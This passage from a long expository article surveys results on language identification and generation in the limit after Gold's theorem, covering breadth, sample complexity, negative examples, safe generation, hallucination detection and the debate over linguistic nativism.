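In the first two steps the learner may output −5, which is wrong. At step 4 it first considers the target, L₃, but L₃ is not critical because the earlier candidate L₂ still fits the examples and does not contain −3. The learner keeps drawing from L₂, and its outputs are correct because L₂ is contained in L₃. The example −3 then rules out L₁ and L₂, and L₃ becomes the last critical candidate. Every output from step 3 on is correct, although the learner does not start drawing from L₃ itself until step 8.

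The proof for any countable class works the same way. Suppose the target is K₄₀. Each of the 39 candidates before it either contains the whole target or is missing one of the target's strings. If it is missing one, that string eventually appears and rules the candidate out. After finitely many steps, every earlier candidate that still fits contains the target, so the target is critical from then on. Once the learner has also reached K₄₀ on the list, the last critical candidate is either K₄₀ or a later one. A later one can be critical only if it lies inside K₄₀, so the learner's output belongs to the target in both cases.

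This method resembles the subset principle of guessing the smallest language that fits, but it compares each candidate only with those before it on the list. This restriction is needed because there may be no smallest fitting language. For example, in the class of progressions with extra numbers, we can always shrink a fitting candidate by starting its progression later and keeping the examples so far as extras.

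The method does not identify the target. If the target is L∞, the last critical candidate keeps changing as lower numbers appear, which is failure by Gold's standard. The method still produces correct examples, because all the candidates lie inside L∞.

A program can run a version of the method if it can test whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. It can't always tell whether one infinite language contains another, so it compares the candidates only on the first m strings over the alphabet. It raises m until the last candidate that still looks critical contains a new string among those m. Raising m can disqualify that candidate, but this happens fewer than t times at step t, so the search ends. The output is still safe because the program has already compared the candidates on that string.

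The theorem requires the class to be countable. If the target could be any infinite set of strings, an adversary could defeat every learner by never showing a string that the learner has already output. The target would then be the set of strings shown, and every new string the learner output would be outside it. Generation is still possible for some uncountable classes, and *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a condition that covers classes of every size. It also proves that if any learner can generate from a class, so can one that ignores the order and repetition of the examples. In contrast, Gold's result on primitive recursive texts showed that the order of the examples can matter a great deal for identification by a program.

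### How many examples generation needs

For a finite class of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the stronger result that after some fixed number of distinct examples, the learner's outputs are always correct, regardless of the target language or the order of the examples.

No fixed number of examples guarantees identification, even with two candidate languages. For example, one language might contain all strings and the other only those of even length. If the first is the true language, the adversary can still show any number of even-length strings before showing an odd-length one. A learner that only has to generate can output new even-length strings from the start and never be wrong, because they belong to both languages.

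For a finite class, m + 1 distinct examples are enough, where m is the largest number of strings shared by any group of candidates that have only finitely many strings in common. The candidates that still fit after m + 1 examples all contain those examples, so they share more than m strings. They must therefore share infinitely many, and any shared string that has not yet appeared is a correct output.

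*Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that no smaller number of examples is enough and that the number can be enormous. If the adversary shows exactly the m strings that a group of languages shares, any new string is missing from at least one language in the group, and that language could be the target.

They give an example with two simple languages, whose alphabet has 20 symbols, numbered 1 to 20. In the first language, each odd symbol appears at most once in a string and each even symbol at least once. In the second, these roles are reversed. The two languages share only the strings in which every symbol appears exactly once, and there are 20! of these, or about 2.4 quintillion. An adversary can show all of them before the learner can be sure of a correct output. With a less adversarial text, the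 problem could end at once, since a single string that repeats an even symbol rules out the second language.

For regular languages, the number of examples needed can grow double-exponentially with the number of candidates. Arenas and colleagues construct four regular languages, each recognized by a fairly small automaton, for which 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ distinct examples are not enough. For context-free languages, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number, even for two grammars at a time. Arenas and colleagues show this by building, for any program, a pair of grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after t steps. A sufficient number of examples would put an upper limit on t, and so reveal whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

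Generation can be just as slow for a class that is easy to identify in Gold's sense. Angluin's pattern languages are learnable from positive examples, but Arenas and colleagues find pairs of these languages, with patterns of length 44n and 2, that share 2ⁿ strings.

For a finite class, these numbers guarantee success whatever the target is. For an infinite class, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, give a learner for which the number of distinct examples needed depends on the target but still not on the order of the examples. The learner goes down the list and keeps a running intersection of the candidates that fit the examples, skipping any candidate that would make the intersection finite. Its output is correct once it has reached the target on the list and has seen more distinct strings than there are in any finite intersection of the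 target with a group of earlier candidates. The learner must be able to tell whether such an intersection is finite. Charikar and Pabbaraju also prove that a learner that starts with no other information about the languages cannot achieve this guarantee just by testing individual strings for membership, even if the class has only two languages.

Generation is much faster on average than these worst cases suggest. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that, for every countable class of infinite languages, some learner's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of random draws. The number of draws needed before this fall begins depends on the distribution. Generation can also take less memory than identification. Flammarion and colleagues describe a setting in which a learner needs only polynomial memory to learn a hypothesis that captures every sufficiently long string of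 the target language, but exponential memory to identify the language exactly.

### Correctness and breadth

A learner that outputs only positive integers is correct, but if the target is L∞, it never produces a negative number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw the same tendency in their general method, which may draw from thinner and thinner parts of the target as examples accumulate. They asked whether a learner could be correct and still cover the whole target.

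In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas consider a learner that, after each example, has a set of strings it might output. The learner generates *with breadth* if, from some point on, this set consists of exactly the strings of the target language that have not yet appeared. They show that if no learner can identify a class of languages, then no learner in a very wide family can generate from it with breadth, whether the examples are chosen by an adversary or drawn at random.

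When an adversary chooses the examples, a learner that achieves breadth could be used to identify the target. Once the learner has breadth, the strings it might output and the examples so far together make up the target. Comparing this set with the listed candidates on more and more strings, as in the translation of behaviorally correct guesses, would then identify the target. So if no learner can identify the class, no learner can achieve breadth on it.

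To make these comparisons, a program must be able to determine whether the learner might output a given string. Kalavasis and his co-authors prove that this is possible for any system that, like a language model, builds its output one symbol or word fragment at a time, with a finite computation for each.

Charikar and Pabbaraju studied a more lenient requirement, *exhaustive generation*. From some step on, whenever the examples stop, the learner must be able to go on producing strings forever with only finitely many mistakes. Those strings, together with the examples and its earlier outputs, must include every string in the target language.

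No learner can do this for the chain of integers. The adversary proceeds in stages, as in the proof of Gold's theorem, but ends the stage for Lₙ when the learner, if given no more examples, would produce only finitely many numbers below −n. The learner must eventually reach this point, because the sequence could be a text for Lₙ. But at the end of every stage the learner would leave out infinitely many negative numbers, so it fails on L∞.

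Exhaustive generation is sometimes possible where identification is not. For the class that contains the set of all integers and every set that omits exactly one integer, a learner can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It makes at most one mistake and outputs every element of the target. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that exhaustive generation is possible for a countable class exactly when every language in it has the weaker kind of tell-tale set that also determines whether a class can be identified up to finitely many errors. Exhaustive generation is therefore limited in much the same way as identification.

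### How much of the target a learner can cover

Covering part of the target is easier. On the chain of integers, a learner can go beyond the positive numbers. Once −5 has appeared, every integer above −5 is safe. The learner can also risk outputting the next integer below each new minimum. If the target is L₃, this produces exactly one mistake, −4. If the target is L∞, the learner outputs some negative numbers before the adversary does, even if the adversary reveals them one at a time in descending order.

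One way to measure breadth is to list the target's strings in a fixed order and calculate the share of the first n that the learner ever outputs before they appear in the text. The *lower asymptotic density* is the lowest value that this share keeps coming arbitrarily close to as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, recall that the original method has density zero in some cases, but that a better one, from their earlier work, guarantees one half for every countable class. No learner can guarantee more with one output per example, because even if it knows the target, an adversary that takes turns with it can present about half the strings first. With three outputs per example, the highest possible guarantee would be three quarters.

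A learner can do well on this measure and still miss long stretches of the target. Suppose the target is the set of positive integers, and the learner outputs all of them except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k. The gaps grow without limit, but they are so far apart that the asymptotic density is 1. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also use the *lower Banach density*, which measures the learner's share in every large window of the target. It is zero in this example.

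They prove that for some countable classes, an adversary can force every eventually correct learner to a lower Banach density of zero, so the learner leaves arbitrarily large windows almost empty. The adversary uses long sequences of nested candidates. It shows strings from a small candidate until the learner outputs only strings from that candidate, then reveals a string from the next larger one, and continues outward. The adversary claims the first string of each new layer, so if a window contains only one string from each of many layers, it can claim them all. The risk that worked on the chain of integers does not help here, because the adversary can use further candidates to punish it.

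Kleinberg and Wei determined the best possible lower Banach density for every target in every countable class, with the strings arranged along a line, in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026). This value can be anything from zero to one half, depending on how the candidate languages are nested. A single learner can achieve the best value for every target in the class.

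This stops being true if the strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions and the windows are boxes. Language models similarly represent texts as lists of numbers, with related texts close together. Kleinberg and Wei describe a class with one special target. Some learner guarantees a density of one quarter on that target, and another guarantees one half on all the others. But no single learner can have guarantees for the special target and the others that add up to more than one half, so a learner that guarantees one half on the others can guarantee nothing on the special one. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which targets matter more.

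Allowing a learner more mistakes does not always let it cover more of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers learners that keep making mistakes at a fixed rate. For every density up to one half and every error rate above zero, it constructs a class on which a learner can achieve both. No learner can achieve a lower error rate on that class, even if it covers almost nothing, or a higher density, even if it makes more mistakes. These classes must be uncountable, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method eventually stops making mistakes on any countable class.

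*Flood and Harvest* (2026) separates the set a learner must stay inside from the set it should cover. In its example, a machine that produces mathematics must stay inside a known set of formally correct statements but should cover an unknown subset of valuable ones. Whether it can cover all the valuable statements depends, again, on Angluin's tell-tale sets.

### What this explains about language models

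Language models learn to write grammatical sentences mostly from text that people have written, in which few sentences are marked as wrong. This is consistent with Gold's theorem, because a system can write grammatical English without having identified the set of all grammatical English sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating correct sentences can be possible even when identifying the language is not. They accept that real models depend heavily on the statistical regularities of text, but argue that generation would be possible in principle without them.

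The theorem does not explain why actual models succeed. The learner in the proof has a list of candidates that is certain to include the target, and it can test any string against any candidate. Training a language model involves no such list. The theorem also does not limit how long the learner may take to start producing only correct examples, and Arenas and colleagues show that this can take far too long to be practical. They suggest that generation may be feasible in practice because the languages that models encounter rarely have large finite intersections, but this is a conjecture that their proofs do not address.

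Users also ask models for particular things, whereas the learner in the theorem may choose whatever is easiest to get right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts, opening strings that the learner must complete. They assume that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt. On the chain of integers, a minus sign would not qualify as a prompt because L₀ contains no negative numbers. A learner that has to judge strings proposed by someone else has even less freedom. If it could correctly accept or reject every string from some point on, it would have identified the target.

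The result on breadth applies more directly to language models, since it covers systems that produce text piece by piece. Kalavasis and his co-authors interpret it as a conflict between avoiding *hallucination* (producing plausible falsehoods) and avoiding *mode collapse* (producing only a narrow range of outputs). For example, a model that could output only the sentence "I am a language model" would never hallucinate, but it would be an extreme case of mode collapse.

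But their standard counts every string that a model could output, however improbable. A typical language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so it fails the standard even if it hardly ever produces a false statement. So the theorem doesn't show how often a model must be wrong. It also doesn't apply unchanged to models that receive corrections after their initial training, because Kalavasis and his co-authors prove that negative examples make generation with breadth possible for every countable class.

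## The assumption that the learner never sees a negative example

Positive examples never refute a guess that is too large, but a string marked as outside the target can. A learner that sees every string, each marked as inside or outside the target, can identify many more classes, as Gold's table showed. Later researchers have studied how much of this marking a learner needs, and whether other kinds of information can replace it.

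### Learning from an informant

With an informant, which labels every string, Gold's learner uses a method he called *identification by enumeration*. The learner lists the candidates as K₁, K₂, K₃, … and always guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each candidate listed before the target differs from it on some string, and the label on that string eventually rules the candidate out, even if the candidate contains the whole target and more.

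If Gold's chain is ordered L∞, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and the target is L₃, the informant might begin with a (yes), aaaaa (no), aa (yes), aaaa (no), aaa (yes). The learner guesses L∞, L₁, L₂, L₂ and L₃ in turn, then stays with L₃.

If the learner can be any function, this method identifies every countable class, a result that Li and colleagues credit to Gold. Uncountable classes still cannot be identified, just as they cannot be identified from a text.

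A program can use the method if it can list the candidates and test any string for membership in each. This is possible for the primitive recursive languages but not for all recursive languages, because no program can list exactly the programs that always give a yes-or-no answer. No other computable method works for all recursive languages either, because an adversary can defeat every program.

1. The adversary labels the strings in a fixed order. At any point, it considers two ways to continue: "no" for every remaining string, or "yes" for the next string and "no" for the rest.
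2. These continuations describe two different finite languages. A successful learner must settle on a different guess for each, so it must change its present guess on at least one of them.
3. The adversary runs the learner on both continuations until it finds such a change, keeps the labels up to that point, and starts again.

The adversary is a program, so the language it builds is recursive. The learner does not identify that language because it changes its guess infinitely often.

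*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) studies the related problem of learning computable functions from their inputs and outputs. These examples also aren't enough to learn every computable function, but every such function becomes learnable when the learner also gets approximate information about how long the computation takes. Without that information, a learner testing candidate programs can't distinguish a slow program from one that will never finish.

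### How many negative examples are needed

The learner needs only one negative example to handle Gold's chain. It guesses L∞ until it sees a string of a's marked as incorrect, and from then on guesses the smallest language that fits the correct examples. If the target is L₃, the marked string could have 900 letters. That string gives almost no information about which finite language is the target, but it rules out L∞, and the learner can then identify L₃ from the correct examples.

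This works only if the marked string is certain to arrive whenever the target is finite. If the adversary may withhold it, the learner has no reason to drop L∞, and Gold's theorem applies again. The marked string must also belong to the language the learner has to reject. Marking b as incorrect would not help, since no language in the chain contains b.

Other classes need more than one negative example. One such class contains the set of all integers and every set that lacks one or two of them. If the adversary has to mark only one missing integer and marks 40, the target could be the set that lacks only 40 or any set that lacks 40 and one other integer, and positive examples alone cannot settle which. Two marks would be enough, because the learner could guess the set that lacks exactly the integers marked so far. Similarly, the learner needs k marks for sets that lack at most k integers.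 If the sets may lack any finite number of integers, no fixed number of marks is enough. The regular languages include a copy of this last class, so no fixed number is enough for them either, as long as an adversary chooses which strings to mark.

A helpful teacher who knows the learner's list of candidate languages needs only finitely many negative examples to teach any language in a countable class. Suppose the target is K₅, the fifth language on the list, and the learner uses identification by enumeration. The positive examples rule out every earlier candidate that lacks part of the target. For each remaining earlier candidate, the teacher can give one negative example, a string that the candidate contains and the target does not. This takes at most four negative examples for K₅, and the number for other languages depends on their place on the list.

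A learner that can ask questions may get useful labels without a teacher's help. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) let a learner ask a fixed number of times whether a string belongs to the target language. The learner only has to generate correct strings, and the class of candidate languages is finite. They find that truthful answers can sometimes exponentially reduce the number of examples the learner needs. In their bounds, f answers have roughly the same effect as removing f candidates from the class.

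### Examples of what to avoid

In practice, negative examples often come from a particular source, such as a collection of harmful texts. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this with two unknown languages, a target K and a harmful language H. The learner sees every string of K with the label 1 and every string of H with the label 0. The languages may overlap, so a string can appear first as a member of K and much later as harmful. In *safe identification*, the learner must identify the safe language, meaning the strings in K that are not in H.

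A proof using sets of integers shows that some classes make this impossible. The target K is the set of all integers, and the adversary lists them all with the label 1. It also lists 0, 2, 4 and so on as harmful. It then adds negative integers to the harmful list one at a time, each time waiting until the learner guesses the safe language that fits the labels so far.

| Stage | Integers shown as harmful | Safe language if H contains no others |
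|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, … | All negative integers and the positive odd numbers |
| 2 | The same and −1 | All integers from −2 downward and the positive odd numbers |
| 3 | The same and −2 | All integers from −3 downward and the positive odd numbers |

If some stage never ends, the learner never guesses the safe language for that stage, and the adversary makes that language the right answer. If every stage ends, H contains all the negative integers, the safe language is the set of positive odd numbers, and the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

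The possible harmful languages form an ascending chain, and the class also contains their union. The label 1 carries no information, because every integer the learner sees has it. The learner is therefore trying to identify H from a text for H, which Gold proved impossible for such a class.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that there are classes on which every learner fails even when it sees harmful examples. They conclude that with only part of the negative examples, "the inferential power of the learner does not increase". This doesn't follow, because on other classes, such as Gold's chain, harmful examples let a learner succeed where it would otherwise fail. Suppose K comes from the chain, H never overlaps with K, and H contains at least one string of a's whenever K is finite. The learner can then infer from the first harmful string of a's that K is finite, and it can identify K, which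 it could not do from correct examples alone.

The paper explains the failure by noting that some strings may be neither safe nor harmful, so the learner need not see every negative example. In its construction, however, every integer is either safe or harmful, and the learner fails even though it eventually sees every harmful one. Seeing every negative example can therefore be as inadequate as seeing every positive one. The learner lacks reliable positive examples, because an integer such as −50 may carry the label 1 for a million steps and then turn out to be harmful. If only safe integers got the label 1, the examples would amount to an informant, and identification by enumeration would succeed.

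### Detecting errors

A learner might only have to check another system's outputs, which looks like an easier task. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) models this task with a target K, the set of all true statements, and a set G of all the statements that a language model can produce. The detector sees a text for K and can test whether any given statement is in G. From some point on, it must be right about whether G contains anything outside K.

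They prove that a detector exists for a countable class exactly when the class is learnable from text. One direction is straightforward. If a learner can identify K, the detector runs it and checks at step t whether any of the first t strings is in G but not in the learner's current guess. Once the guess is right, the detector eventually finds an error if there is one, and otherwise keeps reporting none.

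For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. The learner runs a separate copy of it on each candidate, treating that candidate as the model's set of outputs. It then guesses the first candidate on its list that fits the examples and in which the detector currently reports no error. A candidate that lacks a string of the target eventually fails to fit. If a candidate contains the whole target plus extra strings, it always fits, but the detector eventually reports an error in it. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner settles on it.

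Gold's chain therefore has no detector. If a model can produce every string of a's, it makes no errors when the target is L∞ and infinitely many when the target is L₃, and a text may be consistent with both targets for arbitrarily long. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the result with a different class, the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, but they mistakenly state that it has no detector. Each positive integer has finitely many divisors, so the class has finite thickness. A learner can identify the target by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples, so a detector exists by their own theorem.

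Labeled errors make detection possible for every countable class. The detector reports no error until the data include a string that is labeled false and belongs to G, and it reports an error from then on. If G contains a false statement, an informant must eventually include it. This rule doesn't use the true statements or the list of candidates, so it works for uncountable classes too.

Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs. Their rule needs only one, but it must be an error that the model can make, and nobody knows in advance which errors those are. They take the result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. But their standard is strict, because one false statement among infinitely many true ones counts against the model as much as making only false statements. They suggest studying a looser version in which the detector only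 has to detect when the proportion of errors exceeds some threshold.

### Producing only safe strings

A learner can generate new correct strings for every countable class of infinite languages, but this does not by itself show that it can generate safe ones. Anastasopoulos and colleagues define *safe generation* as requiring the learner to eventually output only new strings that are in K and not in H. If there are only finitely many safe strings, the learner must eventually report that it has nothing safe to produce.

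Safe generation has been argued to be at least as hard as identification, because a safe generator can be used to build a learner that identifies a target from text.

1. Take two candidates, M and N, and run the generator with M as the target and N as the harmful language. If M lies inside N, there is nothing safe to produce. Otherwise the generator eventually produces a string that is in M but not in N.
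2. Do this for every pair of candidates considered so far, and put smaller languages before the larger ones that contain them.
3. Guess the first language in this order that fits the examples.

The last step doesn't work for every class. In the chain of integer sets, where Lₙ contains the integers from −n upward, we already know which sets contain which, and Gold's theorem still holds. If the target is L∞, the set of all integers, the adversary can reveal lower integers so slowly that some Lₙ always fits the examples so far and comes before L∞ in the order. The published proof assumes that the examples eventually rule out all such smaller languages, but there are infinitely many, and there may be no step by which all of them have been ruled out.

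The method of Karbasi and colleagues repairs the argument. To test a candidate language, the learner gives the generator the candidate's strings as the target and the examples of the unknown language as the harmful strings. If the candidate lies inside the unknown language, the generator eventually reports that nothing is safe. If the candidate contains infinitely many strings outside the unknown language, the generator eventually produces some of them. The learner can guess the first candidate that fits the examples and for which the generator reports nothing safe. This leaves candidates that exceed the unknown language by only finitely many strings, but adding # marks to every string, as before, makes any such difference infinite. A generator that worked for all classes would thus allow a learner to identify every countable class, which Gold's theorem rules out.

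This argument relies on the generator reporting when nothing is safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation is impossible in general even if the learner may output anything when nothing is safe. An example with positive integers supports their claim. Let the target Kₙ contain all even numbers and the first n odd numbers, and let the harmful language Hₙ contain the even numbers that are not divisible by 2ⁿ⁺¹. For n = 1, the safe numbers are 1 and the multiples of 4. The set of all positive integers is also a candidate target, and the set of all even numbers is also a candidate harmful language.

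In stage n, the adversary first shows the first n odd numbers as members of K. It then shows the rest of Kₙ and Hₙ, correctly labeled, until the learner outputs an even number. The learner must eventually output one, because the only new safe numbers are now multiples of 2ⁿ⁺¹. If every stage ends, and each shows enough numbers for the lists to be complete, K contains all the positive integers and H all the even ones. Every odd number is then safe, but the learner has output a harmful number infinitely often.

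Safe generation is possible if every candidate target has infinitely many strings outside every candidate harmful language. The example violates this condition, since Kₙ has only n numbers outside the set of all even numbers. When the condition holds, the learner picks a candidate target as in ordinary generation, so that its choice eventually lies inside K. It also picks the first candidate harmful language on the list that fits the examples. This choice eventually contains H, because the examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a string of H. The learner then generates strings that are in its chosen target but not in its chosen harmful language, and the condition ensures that there are always infinitely many of them.

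Safe generation is also possible if K and H share only finitely many strings. Each shared string eventually appears in the examples of K, and an ordinary generator never outputs it after that, because it must produce strings that haven't appeared yet. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a narrow definition of harm is easier to satisfy than a broad one, though their results set no limit on how long the learner may take.

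### Pairs known only to differ

Some data show that exactly one of two items belongs to the target without showing which one. Li and colleagues study a learner that receives such data as unordered pairs of strings. Every string in the target appears in some pair, but some strings outside it may never appear. A preference comparison carries more information because it indicates which item is better.

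Every such pair contains a negative example, yet the learner may be worse off than with a text. Suppose the only candidates are two infinite languages with no string in common, {a₁, a₂, a₃, …} and {b₁, b₂, b₃, …}. A single positive example would identify the target. But the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, … fit both languages, so no learner can tell which one is the target.

Li and colleagues show that when neither of two languages contains the other, a learner can distinguish them from pairs only if the languages share at least one string and together contain every string. Two kinds of pair fit both languages. One joins a string found only in the first language to a string found only in the second, and the other joins a string in both languages to a string in neither. If the languages share no string, pairs of the first kind can cover every string in either language. If some string is in neither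 language, the adversary can pair it with every shared string. But if the languages share a string and together contain every string, any pair that includes a shared string conflicts with at least one of them.

A countable class is learnable from pairs exactly when every two such languages meet this condition and every language has a tell-tale set. (Li and colleagues exclude the empty language and the language of all strings, for which no pairs exist.) The classes learnable from pairs are therefore a proper subset of those learnable from text. Gold's chain stays unlearnable over the letters a and b, because the adversary can pair every example with the string b. Since b is outside every candidate language, the learner can tell which string in each pair is correct, but it gets no more information than it would from a text.

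A learner can tolerate false data better when it learns from pairs than when it learns from a text. Consider the class of sets that each lack exactly one integer. One false example makes this class unlearnable from text. In a correct pair, one of the two integers must be the missing one. If the target lacks 4, every correct pair contains 4, as in {4, 9} and {4, −2}. For each integer, the learner can count the pairs that do not contain it. The count for 4 stops growing after the last false pair, while the count for every other integer keeps growing. Using these counts, the learner can tolerate any finite number of false pairs without knowing the number in advance.

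### Traces and labels on correct examples

A learner can also avoid Gold's obstacle without negative examples if each correct example comes with information about why it is correct. *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) supposes that a machine accepts exactly the strings of the target language, and that the learner sees each string with a record of the machine's steps. It proves that the learner can then identify any language that a Turing machine can recognize. This covers every class of languages in Gold's table, including the two that no program can identify even with an informant.

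For a finite automaton, the record is the sequence of states it passes through as it reads the string. An automaton for L₃ must enter a new state at every letter of aaa, because returning to an earlier state would let it accept arbitrarily long strings. An automaton for L∞ has only finitely many states, so it must repeat one on any long enough string. A learner can therefore tell from the record, but not from the strings alone, whether the automaton has a loop.

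The general case works because a machine has finitely many instructions. The learner collects the instructions it has seen in use and guesses the machine that has only those. After finitely many examples, it has seen every instruction that the original machine ever uses to accept a string. Its guess then accepts everything in the target language and nothing else, because all the guessed machine's instructions come from the original. This is the same rule that identifies every finite language, applied to instructions instead of strings.

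Such records are very detailed. For a Turing machine, they include the contents of the memory tape at every step. Peng and colleagues also study incomplete and corrupted records and determine how much error a learner can tolerate for various classes of languages.

In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) replace the machine's states with a few colors. Each language has its own rule that assigns a color to every position in a string, based only on the string up to that position. For an alphabet of k letters, they prove that k + 1 colors are enough to make any countable class identifiable. Whenever one candidate language lies inside another, their rules must color some string in the smaller one differently. If the learner has guessed the larger language and the target is the smaller one, that string eventually appears with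 colors that don't match the guess, so a positive example can refute a guess that is too large.

*Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (2026), by the same three authors, reduces the extra information to one color per string, red or blue, for any countable class of infinite languages. To choose the colors, they go through every pair of candidates in which one language contains the other. For each pair, they pick a string from the smaller language that is longer than any picked before, and color it red in the smaller language and blue in the larger. Every other string is blue. These choices never conflict because no string is picked twice. If the class also includes finite languages, a third color can mark all of their strings. Gold's chain needs only two colors, one for the strings of every finite language and another for those of L∞.

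Whoever assigns these colors has to know both the target and the other candidates. The paper proves that a single assignment of red and blue to the strings of every infinite language can work for all countable classes at once, so the colors for a language no longer depend on the other candidates. But it also proves that no such assignment can be a Borel map, and Borel maps include essentially every rule that people can state explicitly. Using any other fixed number of colors does not help. The construction makes a separate choice for each of uncountably many languages, and nobody could carry it out to label actual examples.

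## What the theorem was taken to show about children

Children learn the grammar of their language. Gold's theorem seems to imply that they could not do so from correct examples alone if their language could be almost any set of sentences. Some linguists and psychologists concluded that children are born with knowledge that narrows the possibilities. This view, *linguistic nativism*, owes most to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who defended it before Gold's paper appeared. Its opponents, the empiricists, hold that children learn language with abilities they also use for other purposes.

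Empiricists and nativists agree that children are born with complex minds, as the philosopher Gabe Dupre explains in *Innateness and Language*. The empiricist psychologist Michael Tomasello, for example, explains language learning by innate abilities to recognize patterns, work out what other people are thinking, attend to things and cooperate. Empiricists deny only that humans have innate systems dedicated to learning language. An argument from Gold's theorem to nativism therefore has to show that something restricts what the child learns, that the restriction is innate, and that it is specific to language.

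### Gold's three explanations

In 1967, Gold recognized that his result was hard to reconcile with children's success in learning language, and he offered three possible explanations. The first was that the class of possible human languages is much smaller than models of syntax suggested, so that even if English is context-sensitive, not every context-sensitive language could be a human language. The second was that children receive negative examples that observers have not noticed. The third was that the texts children hear are restricted in some way, so that they can learn from the absence of a string.

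Only the first explanation leads toward nativism. Gold added that it amounts to saying the child starts with more information about the target. Clark and Lappin (2013) quote and reject this remark in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, because a learner can succeed on a small class without knowing which class it is.

### From the theorem to innate grammar

Linguists and psychologists at first ignored Gold's paper, as the psycholinguist Willem Levelt recalls in *On Learnability* (1979). In a review he wrote in 1972, Levelt connected it with Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie's proof that the grammars Chomsky proposed in 1965 could generate every recursively enumerable language. If children knew only that their language had such a grammar, the class of candidate languages would be unlearnable by Gold's standard. Levelt suggested that linguists might have to make these grammars less powerful,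 so this early use of Gold's results challenged Chomsky's own theory.

*Formal models of language learning*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker (1979), explained Gold's results to researchers on child language, most of whom did not know them. Pinker accepted that adults rarely correct children's grammar, and described four ways a learner could still succeed. The examples might come in a helpful order or have known probabilities, the standard of success might be looser, or the learner might consider only some hypotheses. Pinker wrote that choosing the last option commits us to "at least a weak form of nativism".

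Not everyone who cited the theorem explained how it supports nativism. Johnson reconstructs the argument in five steps:

1. If there are no constraints on language acquisition, then either children have access to negative examples or human languages are unlearnable.
2. If there are constraints, they are innate.
3. Children do not have access to negative examples.
4. Human languages are learnable.
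5. Therefore, there are innate constraints on language acquisition.

The argument uses Gold's theorem only at step 1. A child with no constraints could take almost any set of sentences to be the target language. The candidates would then include an ascending chain together with its union, and no learner could identify every candidate from text.

The philosopher Barbara Scholz (2004), in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, lists the conditions that must all hold for the theorem to conflict with children's success in learning language. Children must receive a text, learn by testing hypotheses, identify the target language in the limit, and acquire a grammar that generates exactly that language. The class of human languages must also be superfinite.

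Taken literally, the last condition is false. As Pinker notes, no human language is finite, because a speaker can always make a new sentence by putting "he insists that" in front of an old one. The class of human languages therefore cannot be superfinite. It would be just as unlearnable if it contained an ascending chain of infinite languages together with the union of that chain, but the theorem gives no reason to think it does.

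### A model with innate constraints

In the 1970s, Kenneth Wexler, Peter Culicover and Henry Hamburger tried to work out which innate constraints would make human languages learnable. Their model, which Pinker describes in detail, uses *transformational grammars*. In these grammars, one set of rules builds an underlying structure of nested clauses, and other rules, called transformations, rearrange it into the sentence people say.

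Wexler and Hamburger first assumed that all languages share the same innate rules for underlying structures and differ only in their transformations. They proved that even with this much grammar built in, no learner could identify the transformations from sentences alone.

They and Culicover then let the learner see each sentence together with its meaning. The learner works out the underlying structure from the meaning, applies its current transformations, and compares the result with the sentence. If the two differ, it chooses at random whether to drop a transformation it used or add one that would have produced the right sentence.

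For this to work, a wrong grammar must make a mistake on some fairly simple sentence. If its mistakes showed up only in very complex sentences, the learner might wait arbitrarily long to hear one. The model therefore has two constraints. The *Binary Principle* forbids a transformation from referring to more than two adjacent levels of nested clauses. The *Freezing Principle* forbids a transformation from applying to an arrangement that only another transformation could have created. With both constraints, the probability that the learner has a correct grammar approaches one, and the learner never needs a sentence with more than two levels of embedded clauses.

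Chomsky had independently proposed the same restriction as the Binary Principle to explain why certain sentences are ungrammatical, which is some evidence that human languages obey it. But the constraints only partly explain the model's success. The learner also receives meanings, and the proof relies on probabilities instead of covering every text. Pinker found no indication that the learner would finish within a human childhood.

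### Whether adults correct children

A 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon supported step 3 of the nativist argument. It found no difference in how parents responded to their children's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Later studies found that parents give some responses more often after ungrammatical sentences. In *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that children do not depend on this "noisy feedback". If so, they would need some internal way to unlearn their errors.

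Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, reached a different conclusion after studying records of five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often checked what a child meant by restating it in the conventional form. Because only the wording changed, the child could infer that the adult was correcting it. According to *Conversation et Reformulation dans l'Acquisition du Langage*, adults do this after 40 to 60 percent of the errors children make before the age of three and a half. In one of its examples, a French two-year-old says that a truck has "neus", the mother answers with "pneus" (tires), and the child repeats the correct word.

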